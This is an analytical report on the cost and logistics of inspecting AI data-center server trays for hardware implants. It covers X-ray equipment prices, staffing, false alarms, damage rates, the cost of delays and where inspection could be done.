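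Nobody seems to have published a count of these specialists. Board-level work is easier than recovering the circuit of a modern chip, so a buyer could also recruit engineers who design or repair server boards. Hiring 13 reviewers and one or two specialists looks manageable for a company that buys 100,800 GPUs. Ten specialists would be much harder to find, especially if several AI companies started inspecting at once.

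The reviewers would also have to be trustworthy. A state with $1 billion to spend might find it easier to bribe the person who dismisses alarms than to build an invisible implant. The buyer could send each alarm to two reviewers chosen at random, but that would require 26 reviewers instead of 13.

### AI models as reviewers

General AI models did badly at this kind of work when researchers last tested them. In *UniPCB*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,581 images of circuit boards and about 23,000 questions about them. One task was to draw a box around each defect or component. On a score out of 100 that combines missed and false detections, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24. A much smaller model that the team had trained on board images got 51. The test was lenient about position, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the right area by just over 30%.

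On a separate set of board images, GPT-5 found 86% of the defective ones when each was paired with an image of a normal board as a golden reference, about three times as many as without one. But only 36% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it flagged more than half of the good images. At that rate, people would still have to look at most of the images.

Stronger models have since replaced both, and nobody seems to have published the same test for those, so the results are a poor guide to what a buyer could do with AI today. They also cover manufacturing defects in ordinary images, such as scratches and missing parts. Srinivasan and colleagues found eight studies that apply generative AI to assembled boards, all of which look for defects, and they describe security checks at that stage as unexplored.

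Training data for X-ray images is also scarce. Datasets stay small because marking wires and components pixel by pixel takes so much labor, according to *Efficient Pretraining Model based on Multi-Scale Local Visual Field Feature Reconstruction* (2024). A buyer that scanned 37,800 nearly identical trays would soon have plenty of images of normal boards, but hardly any of implants.

Current AI models could probably already do much of the supporting work, such as reading part markings, matching them with lists of approved suppliers, grouping alarms that have the same cause and drafting the record of each decision. If that cut the time per alarm from three minutes to one, four or five people could handle 9,100 alarms a week.

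A buyer could find out within weeks whether a model can also judge the images. Staff would solder different parts onto a few dozen spare boards, mix images of them with images of clean boards, and count how many altered boards the model misses and how many clean ones it flags. An attacker could run the same test with any model on the market and keep adjusting an implant until it passed, so the buyer would have good reason to keep its choice of model, thresholds and reference images secret.

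## What does inspection cost per server, and how does that compare with the hardware's price?

Inspecting every tray in the reference cluster would cost roughly $13 million (about $340 a tray) with cameras and flat X-ray images, or $63 million (about $1,670 a tray) with slow 3D scans. At recent quotes, the cluster's racks would cost about $9.8 billion, so inspection would add between 0.13% and 0.64% to the price of the hardware. These totals leave out the cost of any delay and rest on several guesses, including a very important one about how many trays the inspectors would damage.

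### Stations and staff

The number of inspection stations follows from the workload:

stations = trays per day × minutes per tray ÷ (1,440 × uptime)

Uptime is the share of a day's 1,440 minutes that a station spends working on trays. An uptime of 80% leaves almost five hours a day for maintenance, calibration, shift changes and waiting.

In the fast case, technicians take off the lid, photograph the tray and take 2D X-ray images of it. The lowest estimates for these steps total 21 minutes, and the fast case allows 30. The slow case uses a 3D laminography scan with the lid on and allows four hours, which is close to the upper estimate for X-raying a tray. With 270 trays arriving a day, the fast case needs eight stations and the slow case needs 57.

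Each station must be staffed around the clock, or 168 hours a week. A full-time employee provides about 35 productive hours a week, so each station takes about five people. That makes 40 people in the fast case and 285 in the slow case, not counting those who review the images.

The cost of inspecting a tray is then

cost per tray = (yearly equipment cost + wages + space, shielding and licenses + reference units) ÷ trays inspected + damage rate × repair cost

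Reference units are trays that the buyer gives up for teardowns and tests.

### Prices of X-ray machines

Companies that sell X-ray machines for electronics rarely publish prices. According to a column in I-Connect007, the price depends mainly on the tube, the detector, the cabinet and the software. Public bodies often disclose what they pay, so their contract notices are better evidence of prices.

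The nearest match to a factory AXI machine is one that Newcastle University bought to inspect power electronics, described in *(NU/1609-6) Supply of an X-ray Inspection System for Electronics Manufacture* (2021). It cost £251,088, about $350,000 at the time, including delivery, commissioning and at least a year's warranty. It is unclear from the notice whether the machine could run on a production line, and a large automated model may well cost more.

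Seeing through a cold plate requires a stronger X-ray tube. *How Much Does a Benchtop X-ray CT Scanner Cost?*, a buyer's guide from the Japanese manufacturer Rigaku, lists prices of $225,000 to $400,000 for benchtop scanners of 100 to 130 kV, and $500,000 to more than $2 million for floor models of 160 to 400 kV. Two actual purchases fall within the price range for floor models. NIST paid $759,500 for a CT scanner, according to its *X-Ray Computed Tomography (XCT) System* (2021). The British research organization TWI (2021) awarded a contract worth £935,000, about $1.3 million, for a scanner with at least 450 kV and its own shielded enclosure.

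The one good recent price for a laminography machine is $2,050,999, the value of a contract NIST awarded to the Californian manufacturer Sigray in April 2026. The specifications in NIST's *CHIPS High-Throughput High-Resolution X-ray Laminography/Tomography System* (2026) require the machine to resolve lines one micrometer wide in chip packages. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks US government contracts, lists two bids and an end date in December 2031, so the price may include several years of support.

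That machine does a very different job, though. It automatically loads samples of up to 10 by 10 centimeters and is required to scan at least half a cubic millimeter a minute. At that minimum speed, a 1,500-square-centimeter circuit board two millimeters thick would take 417 days to scan. A tray scanner could use much coarser images but would need a stronger tube and a far bigger cabinet. Since nobody seems to sell one, its price is a guess. The calculations use $1 million per station in the fast case, including the camera, and $2 million in the slow case, which is the most that Rigaku's *How Much Does a Micro CT Scanner Cost?* (2024) quotes for an automated production-line scanner.

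A service contract costs 8% to 12% of a machine's purchase price per year, according to Rigaku. In a notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, a buyer of X-ray equipment budgeted £750,000 with two years' warranty, but estimated the contract's total value at £1.23 million including later maintenance, consumables and upgrades.

If a buyer spreads the purchase price over five years and pays 10% of it a year for service, a machine costs 30% of its price per year. The estimate for the reference cluster includes a full year of these costs, although deliveries last only 20 weeks, because the machines have to be ready beforehand and may stand idle afterwards. The equipment then costs $2.4 million in the fast case and $34.2 million in the slow case.

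Five years may be optimistic for machines that run day and night. According to Rigaku, a sealed X-ray tube lasts three to seven years in ordinary use, or up to about 10,000 hours. At 80% uptime, a tube could run for about 2,700 hours during the reference cluster's deliveries and 7,000 hours in a full year. A replacement tube costs $50,000 to $100,000. Detectors also wear out as they absorb radiation, and a new sensor costs about $20,000. A buyer would want to know whether the service contract covers this kind of use.

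Space is harder to price. An older Omron machine for large boards measures 2.2 by 2.5 meters and weighs over five metric tons, according to Wotol's used-equipment listing *Omron VT-X700-L X-Ray System*. With room for lifts, benches and waiting trays, a station might take up 25 square meters, so the slow case would need about 1,400 square meters of strong floor. Most factory machines come with their own shielding. *Industrial CT Scanners*, a price comparison from the German scanner rental company Microvista, mentions that some systems need a separate radiation protection room but doesn't give a price for one. The calculations use a guess of $100,000 per station for space, shielding and licenses combined.

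### Delivery times and rentals

Rigaku says a scanner typically takes 4 to 6 months to build and deliver, plus a few days to set up. Microvista gives a lead time of 6 to 18 months, though it has an interest in making purchases look slow. Deliveries to the reference cluster last about 4.5 months, so a buyer who ordered scanners when the first rack arrived might receive them after the last rack. An order for 57 machines of a new design would presumably take longer.

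Renting is faster, since Microvista says it can have a CT scanner in a shipping container on site within a week. The rental costs about €100,000 to €150,000 per 12 weeks, including maintenance and training. Unlike the AXI machines, this scanner could hold a server tray, because it accepts objects of up to 200 kilograms and 1.8 meters long. Renting 57 of them for 20 weeks would cost €9.5 million to €14 million, less than half of the equipment cost in the slow case.

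But Microvista mostly describes work on castings and car parts, and no rental company is likely to have 57 scanners available. The advertised resolution of 20 micrometers also can't apply to a single scan of a whole tray. One or two rented scanners would make more sense as a stopgap, or for checking modules that technicians have removed from a tray.

### Wages

Official US figures give a reasonable idea of what the staff would earn. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 51-9061.00* gives a median wage of $48,570 for inspectors and testers in 2025. For specialists in non-destructive testing, which includes industrial radiographers, O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 17-3029.01* gives $78,350, though that figure covers a broader group of engineering technicians. Computer hardware engineers earned a median of $155,020 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers*.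 WageDex's *Computer Hardware Engineer Salary*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives $161,740 for a year later.

Employers also pay for insurance, pensions and other benefits. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages make up 70% of what private companies spend on their workers. Dividing the wages by 0.7 gives yearly costs of about $69,000 for an inspector, $112,000 for a radiographer and $231,000 for a hardware engineer.

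The calculations assume that staff are employed for half a year, with six weeks of preparation before the 20 weeks of deliveries. That is too short to train radiographers, so the buyer would have to hire qualified ones. If all the station staff earn a radiographer's wage, they cost $2.2 million in the fast case and $15.9 million in the slow case. Both cases also include a team that costs $1.6 million and settles 9,100 false alarms a week, with 13 reviewers on an inspector's wage and ten specialists on an engineer's wage.

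Real pay would probably be higher, because the work includes nights and weekends, often at remote sites, and staff would have to pass background checks meant to keep out foreign spies. But the top tenth of the radiographers' group earns $118,330 or more, 51% above the median, so doubling all the wages should give a fairly safe upper limit.

### The price of a rack

Nvidia doesn't publish rack prices. The best evidence for the previous generation is Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which examined recent purchase orders for GB300 racks. The buyers paid just under $5 million per rack, well below the $6 million to $6.5 million in press reports. The largest cloud companies presumably pay less, because these orders were small. The often-quoted $3 million price is for the older GB200 rack.

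Vera Rubin racks cost more, but sources disagree on how much. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports quotes of $5 million to $7 million, including about $1 million of storage, and warns that many quotes don't include a proper warranty. Chu and colleagues estimate that Vera Rubin's capital cost per GPU is about 45% higher than that of GB300 systems. Applying that increase to Data Gravity's price gives about $7.2 million per rack. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports that Morgan Stanley estimated the cost of the parts at that amount, including $2 million for memory. If that estimate is right, buyers would pay more than this, because the price would also include the server maker's margin.

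The reference cluster's 1,400 racks would cost $9.8 billion at $7 million each, $7 billion at $5 million each, and $10.9 billion at Morgan Stanley's figure. None of these totals includes the building. Data Gravity estimates that a GB300 rack costs about $5.7 million, including getting it into service in an existing data center.

Compute trays make up about 87% of the price of a GB300 rack, according to Data Gravity, and about 90% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack, according to Tom's Hardware. These shares are consistent with *Tariff Armageddon?* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), which estimated that power, cooling and cables made up less than 8% of the cost of the parts in a GB200 rack. If compute trays make up 90% of the price of a $7 million rack, each of its 18 trays is worth $350,000.

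The nine switch trays are much cheaper. Data Gravity's figures imply that the network linking the GPUs accounts for roughly 5% of the rack's price, or about $39,000 per switch tray. This estimate is only a rough guide for Vera Rubin, which has twice as many switch chips per rack as the GB200.

The bare circuit boards, where an attacker might bury an implant, are cheap by comparison. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that all the boards in a Vera Rubin rack cost $116,730, or 1.5% of Morgan Stanley's total.

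Some buyers still choose conventional servers with eight GPUs each. The US seller Colfax lists one with Nvidia B300 GPUs for $515,809, and Exxact, another US seller, lists a comparable server with cheaper options for $413,237. If inspecting such a server cost as much as inspecting a tray, inspection would add less than 0.1% to the server's price in the fast case and 0.3% to 0.4% in the slow case. But the Colfax server is about 36 centimeters high, eight times the height of the example tray, so X-raying it whole would probably take longer and show less.

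### The total

Two inputs are still missing. For reference units, the calculations set aside five compute trays and five switch trays, at about $2 million.

They assume that inspectors break one tray in a thousand, or 38 trays in total, and that each repair costs $100,000. A GB300 GPU module costs about $47,000, according to Data Gravity's figures. Mujtaba reports that GPU costs rise by 57% with Vera Rubin, which suggests about $74,000 per GPU. Ruining a main board with two GPUs could therefore cost $150,000 or more. A broken coolant fitting or network module should be much cheaper to replace.

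| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, one year | $2.4 million | $34.2 million |
| Station staff, half a year | $2.2 million | $15.9 million |
| Reviewers and specialists, half a year | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Space, shielding and licenses | $0.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Reference units | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Damage | $3.8 million | $3.8 million |
| **Total** | **$12.8 million** | **$63.2 million** |
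| Per tray | $340 | $1,670 |
| Per rack | $9,100 | $45,100 |
| Share of $9.8 billion | 0.13% | 0.64% |

If the racks cost $5 million each, inspection would rise to 0.18% of the price in the fast case and 0.9% in the slow case. Even at the old price of $3 million, the slow case would come to only 1.5%. Data Gravity cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $56,000 for the liquid-cooling parts in a Vera Rubin rack, somewhat more than the slow inspection would cost. The lowest and highest price estimates for a rack differ by about $2.8 million, some 60 times the cost of the slow inspection.

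Relative to the hardware's price, inspection costs the most for switch trays. A slow scan takes as long for a $39,000 switch tray as for a $350,000 compute tray, so it adds about 4% to the price of the switch tray but only 0.5% to that of the compute tray. Scanning the switch trays may still be worthwhile, because they carry the traffic between the GPUs and scanning all of them would cost about $21 million.

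### What moves the result

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the new totals for the whole cluster.

| Change | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13 million | $63 million |
| Ten times as many false alarms | $27 million | $78 million |
| All wages double | $17 million | $81 million |
| Inspectors damage 1% of trays | $47 million | $97 million |
| Machines cost twice as much | $15 million | $97 million |
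| Each inspection takes twice as long | $18 million | $118 million |
| Buyer discards the machines after one cluster | $19 million | $154 million |

Damage matters most in the fast case. At a damage rate of 1%, repairs would cost almost three times as much as the original inspection budget. At a damage rate of about 2.4%, the whole program would cost 1% of the hardware's price. Data Gravity notes that the buyer becomes responsible for racks at the seller's loading dock, so the buyer would probably bear this cost unless the contract said otherwise.

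The rate may be lower for Vera Rubin than for older racks. Chu and colleagues describe cables as the major point of failure when workers assembled GB200 and GB300 systems, and the new compute trays have no cables. The CPU's memory now sits in sockets, so a technician could replace a damaged module without replacing the main board. But nobody knows what the rate would be among newly hired crews opening thousands of trays on night shifts. A trial on a few hundred trays would show whether it is closer to 1% or 5%, but confirming a rate as low as 0.1% would take thousands of trays.

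In the slow case, the cost depends mostly on the number of scanners. The $154 million assumes that the buyer pays the full purchase price and a year's service for 57 scanners, then discards them. A company that builds one cluster after another can avoid most of that cost by reusing its scanners. A company can also resell them, but Rigaku advises against buying used industrial scanners because good matches are hard to find, which suggests that resale prices would be poor.

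Reorganizing the work would also lower the cost. The calculations assume that each tray occupies a $2 million scanner for the whole four hours, with an operator standing by. But loading and scanning take at most 160 minutes, and technicians could do the rest at ordinary benches, so 38 scanners would be enough. The manual work takes about 80 minutes per tray and would occupy 19 staffed posts, and four more posts could cover the scanners. That would reduce the staff from 285 to 115 and the total cost to about $42 million, or 0.43% of the hardware's price.

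False alarms could invalidate all of these figures. At the false-alarm rate of the production line that Rao and colleagues studied, the review team would need to be about 105 times as large and would cost about $170 million, more than the rest of the inspection in either case. No buyer could recruit that many specialists, so the inspection would work only if software filtered out most of the alarms first.

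Removing the cold plates would shift the cost from machines to labor. If each teardown took two people 75 to 335 minutes, the compute trays alone would require 120 to 530 staff, costing $7 million to $30 million at a radiographer's pay. Damage could easily add as much again. If technicians broke 1% of the 25,200 compute trays, repairs at $100,000 each would cost $25 million.

Inspecting only some of the trays would reduce the cost almost in proportion. If the buyer inspected one tray in ten, the slow case would need six stations instead of 57 and cost about $8.4 million. That is 13% of the full cost rather than 10%, because the buyer would still need the same reference units.

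## What does a day of delay cost, and when does inspection cause one?

If the whole reference cluster started a day late, the idle hardware would cost its owner about $8 million. Measured by the rent the GPUs could have earned, the loss would be $13 million to $28 million. Inspection stations that keep up with deliveries should delay the cluster by about a day in total. If the stations could inspect only 200 of the 270 trays that arrive each day, the last tray would be ready 49 days late, at a cost of about $390 million in idle hardware. Adding enough stations to prevent that delay would cost about $15 million.

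### Idle hardware

One way to price a late day is to work out what the hardware costs its owner while it does nothing. The owner has money tied up in it, and it loses value as newer chips come out:

holding cost per day = V × (r + 1/L) ÷ 365

V is the price of the hardware, r is the yearly cost of capital (the interest or return that lenders and investors expect), and L is the number of years over which the hardware loses its value.

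At recent quotes, the reference cluster's racks cost about $9.8 billion. The cost of capital depends on who is borrowing and for what. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, pays 7% on almost all of its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings. But buyers of its plain bonds now want 15% to 16%. With a five-year life, the cluster's holding cost would be $7.2 million a day at 7% and $9.7 million at 16%. The calculations below use 10%, which gives $8.1 million a day, or about $5,750 per rack.

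The estimate depends more on the assumed five-year hardware life than on the interest rate. If the hardware lost its value in three years, the cost would rise to $11.6 million a day. The formula also leaves out the cost of the idle building.

### Lost rent

The other way is to ask what the GPUs would have earned:

lost rent per day = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × share of hours in use × 24

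If customers use the GPUs 80% of the time, each dollar of hourly rent per GPU brings in $1.9 million a day across the reference cluster.

At $3 an hour per GPU, the cluster would lose $5.8 million a day, but $3 is now the price of an old chip. In October 2026, the H100, the GPU in the first Colossus, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Blackwell GPUs cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November.

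Price indexes differ even for the same chip. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the rental market, cites early December B200 prices of $8.92 from the index provider Ornn and $6.62 from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

A contract between SpaceX and Google is a closer match in size. Google pays $920 million a month for access to 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). That is about $30 million a day, or $11.50 per GPU-hour. Google presumably pays this whether or not it uses the chips. The fee also covers central processors, memory and related equipment.

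| Basis | Price per GPU-hour | Share of hours paid for | Lost rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | 80% | $13 million |
| B200, Ornn | $8.92 | 80% | $17 million |
| B300, EconoTimes | $10.85 | 80% | $21 million |
| Google's contract | $11.50 | 100% | $28 million |

None of these prices is for Vera Rubin GPUs, which presumably rent for more. A late cluster saves electricity, but not much by comparison. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 200 megawatts costs about $340,000 a day.

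Adding the holding cost to the lost rent would count the holding cost twice, because rent pays for the hardware. Suppose the cluster would earn $19 million a day, at $10 an hour, and costs $8 million a day to hold. The owner is $11 million ahead on a normal day and $8 million behind on a late day, when the cluster earns nothing. The delay therefore costs $19 million, the same as the lost rent, rather than the $27 million given by adding the two figures.

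Lost rent is the better measure for a company that would have rented out the whole cluster or must now rent a substitute. It may overstate the loss if the hardware eventually runs for just as many days, because the owner then earns an extra day's rent at the end. But the chips will be old by then, and judging by H100 prices, that day would earn perhaps a third as much.

Rents are also unstable. SpaceX recently cut its price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. The newsletter discusses fears of a chip glut and cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Prices for large clusters may hold up better. Elon Musk says that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting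 more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

Some companies already have more hardware than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that, according to brokers, AI startups were quietly looking for ways to shed their excess. A company with spare servers loses little if its next cluster is a few days late. The holding cost is therefore the more cautious basis for deciding how much to spend on avoiding delay, and the calculations below use it unless they mention rent. Using lost rent at $10 an hour instead would make every delay about 2.4 times as expensive.

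### The value of being early

AI companies have reasons to hurry that rental prices may not fully reflect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought this had "real commercial consequences" because Anthropic had arguably given up the chance to be first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

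Companies also show what time is worth to them when they rent computing power from competitors. A Google spokesperson described the SpaceX contract as "bridge capacity" for customer demand that had grown faster than expected. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX even more, $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 once all the contracted capacity has arrived, according to *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is about $100 million a day for computing power that Anthropic could in principle have built for itself later.

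These payments suggest that the rent already includes part of the value of being early, so the full value shouldn't be added to it. A company might still value a lead more highly than the market does. If it thought a six-week lead over a competitor was worth $1 billion, each day would be worth about $24 million, which is within the range of the rents above.

But a cluster that starts a day late delays a model by a day only if the next training run is ready to start and the company has no other cluster to run it on. In Amodei's example, the first Claude was finished but stayed off the market for half a year, which is a much bigger sacrifice than a late delivery of servers.

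### Stations that keep up

If inspectors finish trays as fast as they arrive, inspection delays every rack, including the last, by the time one rack takes to pass through. If that is one day, the cluster is finished one day late, even though inspectors handle 1,400 racks.

A one-day delay per rack is a reasonable planning figure for inspection. Removing and replacing a rack's trays takes 2.7 to 9 hours, and a slow scan keeps the last tray away for up to four hours, which leaves some of the day for people to look at the images. Delaying every rack by a day costs about $8 million in idle hardware, whether racks start work individually or all together.

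A day of delay adds a lot to the cost of a quick inspection. The fast case, which uses cameras and flat X-ray images, rises from about $13 million to $21 million for the whole cluster. The slow case, which uses 3D scans, rises from $63 million to $71 million, or 0.73% of the price of the racks.

Longer waits soon cost more than the inspection. If each rack sat idle for a week while specialists resolved its last few alarms, the idle hardware would cost $56 million. A buyer could avoid most of that cost by keeping spare modules, so technicians can replace a suspicious one and release the rack.

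### Stations that fall behind

A backlog works differently because it grows for as long as deliveries continue. Call the delivery period T, the number of trays that arrive each day λ, and the number that the stations can inspect each day μ. In total λT trays arrive, and inspecting them takes λT/μ days. If μ is smaller than λ, the last tray is late by

λT/μ − T = T(λ/μ − 1)

In the reference cluster, 270 trays arrive a day for 140 days. If the stations inspect 200 a day, 9,800 trays are still waiting when the last truck arrives. The stations need another 49 days to inspect them, so the delay is 140 × (270/200 − 1) = 49 days.

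If the cluster can't start until every rack is ready, 49 days of idle hardware cost about $390 million, or about $950 million at a rent of $10 an hour. If racks can start work as they clear inspection, the cost is half as much, because the first racks hardly wait, the last ones wait seven weeks, and the average delay is 24.5 days. Which case applies depends on how the company uses the cluster. The company can serve customers with a few racks at a time, but a training run designed for 100,800 GPUs may have to wait for nearly all of them.

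The formula applies to every step a tray must pass through, including image review. At 9,100 false alarms a week, the cluster needs 13 reviewers. Ten reviewers could settle only 7,000 a week, and by the end the review would be six weeks behind. Almost every tray would wait, because each has about five alarms. The idle hardware would cost about $340 million, while three more reviewers for half a year would cost about $100,000.

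A late start can be just as damaging. Suppose the 57 scanners that the slow case requires reach the site four weeks after the first racks. Together they can inspect 274 trays a day, barely more than the number arriving, so they could not clear the backlog until deliveries ended. The last tray would be 26 days late, which would cost about $210 million. Such a delay is realistic because scanners take months to build.

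A company that has promised the cluster to a customer may lose money all at once when it misses a deadline, instead of steadily with each day of delay. SpaceX's contract with Google set a deadline of September 30, 2026. If SpaceX missed it, Google could, after a one-month grace period, end the deal or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Under terms like these, a day or two of inspection probably wouldn't make the builder lose the contract, but a 49-day backlog would outlast the grace period by almost three weeks. Google's commitment was worth about $30 billion over its full term, although either side could end it with 90 days' notice.

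### The price of more stations

In the slow case, each station inspects 4.8 trays a day and costs just under $1 million, including its staff and floor space. The table compares different numbers of stations, assuming that trays arrive at a perfectly even pace and that the cluster has to be complete before it starts. It leaves out the one day each rack spends in inspection.

| Slow stations | Trays a day | Last tray late by | Cost of stations | Cost of delay | Total |
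|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 144 | 123 days | $29 million | $987 million | $1,016 million |
| 42 | 202 | 48 days | $41 million | $383 million | $424 million |
| 50 | 240 | 18 days | $49 million | $141 million | $190 million |
| 55 | 264 | 3 days | $54 million | $26 million | $79 million |
| 57 | 274 | 0 days | $56 million | $0 | $56 million |

Installing too few scanners will almost certainly cost a buyer far more in delay than it saves. Going from 42 stations to 57 costs about $15 million and saves more than $380 million. Even if each rack starts running as soon as it clears inspection, which halves the cost of delay, 57 stations is still the cheapest choice in the table.

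If deliveries were perfectly even, the 58th station would be of no use. Real deliveries are uneven, so some spare capacity is worth having. A slow station pays for itself if it lets the cluster start about three hours earlier. A fast station costs about $700,000 and pays for itself if it lets the cluster start two hours earlier.

How many spare stations that justifies depends on the size and timing of the peaks. After an early peak, the stations have months to clear the backlog, but a peak at the end delays the last rack directly. Suppose the final week brings 140 racks instead of the usual 70. With 57 slow stations, the last tray would be almost seven days late, at a cost of $55 million. If the buyer knew this would happen and needed the complete cluster, adding stations would pay for itself up to a total of about 80, which would cut the delay to just under three days.

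If the peak is less likely, far fewer stations are worth having. If such a week had a 50% chance, even the 58th station would cost slightly more than it saved on average. With the same 50% chance, but with each late day valued at the lost rent of $10 an hour, about 88 stations would be worth having. If each rack could start work as soon as it cleared inspection, the busy final week would cost only about $2.7 million in idle hardware, and no spare slow station would be worth its price.

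Spare capacity is cheap with fast stations because each one inspects 38 trays a day. Going from eight stations to 14 costs about $4 million and almost eliminates the delay from a double final week. That would be worthwhile even if the chance of such a week were about one in six. A sensible buyer would therefore install about twice as many fast stations as the average workload requires, but would add spare slow scanners only if it needed the complete cluster and expected a late surge.

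### A confirmed implant

If a laboratory confirmed that a part was an implant, the buyer would have to decide whether to stop accepting racks from the same factory and whether to trust those already running. Nobody seems to have published an account of this happening at a data center, so any estimate of the costs has to rely on examples.

Suppose the confirmation comes halfway through the deliveries, when 700 racks are on site. If the buyer halts shipments for four weeks while investigators trace the part, and the supplier can't catch up afterwards, the cluster will be finished four weeks late. The delay would cost about $225 million in idle hardware.

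The 18,900 trays in the 700 racks passed inspection before anyone knew what to look for. If the buyer has kept the images from those inspections, software can search them for the same part without anyone touching a tray. This is a good reason to store every image, even at tens of terabytes a day. The search would miss a part that was hidden from the original scan, for example under denser metal.

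A physical recheck takes longer. With shipments halted, the 57 slow stations could recheck all the trays in about nine days if a half-hour examination were enough to find the known implant. Keeping the 700 racks switched off for that long would cost about $35 million. If each tray needed another four-hour scan, the recheck would take 69 days and cost about $280 million. The supplier might also have to replace boards, and at the normal delivery rate of 70 racks a week, replacing half the racks on site would take five weeks.

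Counting these costs against inspection would be misleading, because the attacker caused them and the implant would still be in the cluster without inspection. But inspection does cause false suspicions. If people studied the images and still couldn't settle 1% of the weekly alarms, the buyer would have 91 suspicious parts a week. It couldn't halt shipments for each one, so it would need to decide beforehand what evidence justifies a halt, such as a laboratory result or the same unexplained part in several trays.

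A state that wanted to slow down a rival could also plant a crude implant for inspectors to find. If finding one cheap chip could shut down a cluster for weeks, the chip would be effective sabotage even if it never ran. A buyer is less exposed to this if it can use serial numbers and build records to limit the halt to one factory or batch.

### Delays from other causes

Power and cooling can delay a cluster for much longer than a well-run inspection would. At Colossus 2, the first cooling equipment was ready about six weeks before the gas turbines appeared to be connected. Leaving the reference cluster's hardware idle for that long would cost about $340 million, more than five times the entire cost of the slow inspection.

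New hardware also causes delays. The largest cloud companies needed a month to bring Vera Rubin into production. One day for inspection is small by comparison, but it adds to the total unless inspectors can work while the racks are waiting for something else. During a six-week wait for power, for example, stations that inspect 200 trays a day could clear 8,400 of the 9,800 trays in the backlog described earlier.

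Anthropic provides the clearest recent case of an AI company accepting a delay for security. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company delayed it mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

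Earlier in the year, according to Nolan (2026), Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks.

Anthropic postponed a training run rather than the construction of a cluster, so it could presumably keep using its GPUs to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Multiplying six weeks by the daily cost of idle hardware would therefore greatly overstate what it gave up. The decision still suggests that a leading company would accept one day's delay to inspect its servers if it believed inspection made its weights safer. A 49-day backlog would be harder to accept, because it is a week longer than the six-week minimum delay Amodei called very substantial and would also leave new hardware idle.

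## Where could inspection be done so that it does not hold up the build?

Images are clearest when taken at the factory that makes the circuit boards, because cold plates do not yet cover the parts. But anyone who handles the hardware afterward could tamper with it, so a buyer also needs a check closer to the data center. At the reference cluster, checking every tray electronically, imaging each one quickly and scanning 2% of them slowly in 3D would require about ten stations and cost roughly $15 million. This would add about a day to the build, or no time if the racks have to wait for power anyway.

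### Five places to inspect

The added days in the table are estimates. Each one costs the reference cluster's owner about $8 million in idle hardware.

| Place | Days added | View of the parts | People the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board factory, before the cold plates go on | 0 | Best, with no copper in the way | Factory staff and everyone who handles the boards later |
| Rack factory, during assembly and testing | 0 to 1 | Cold plates in the way, lids still off | Factory staff and carriers |
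| Inspection hub between factory and site | 2 to 4 | Cold plates in the way | Hub staff and carriers |
| Data center, before start-up | 0 to 1 | Cold plates in the way | Site staff |
| Data center, after start-up | 0 | Cold plates in the way | Site staff, while unchecked trays are already running |

Board factories already photograph and X-ray their boards to find soldering faults, so a buyer may only have to ask for the images. F5, which makes network equipment, explains in *Supply-Chain Hacks and Hardware's Role in Security* (2018) that it compares photographs and X-rays of its boards with the design files, and that this can reveal parts that don't belong. The post gives no detection rate, and F5 published it to reassure customers days after Bloomberg's Supermicro story. The buyer would probably have to ask for images of the whole board, not just the places that factory programs check.

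X-raying the boards takes little time. The reference cluster contains 50,400 main boards, which works out to 360 X-rays a day. If each took three minutes, one machine running at 80% uptime could handle them all. Trusting the results is the bigger problem, because an attacker inside the factory could add an implant after the X-ray, or file a clean board's image under a tampered board's serial number. The buyer could send its own inspectors, or X-ray some boards again later and check that the new images match the originals.

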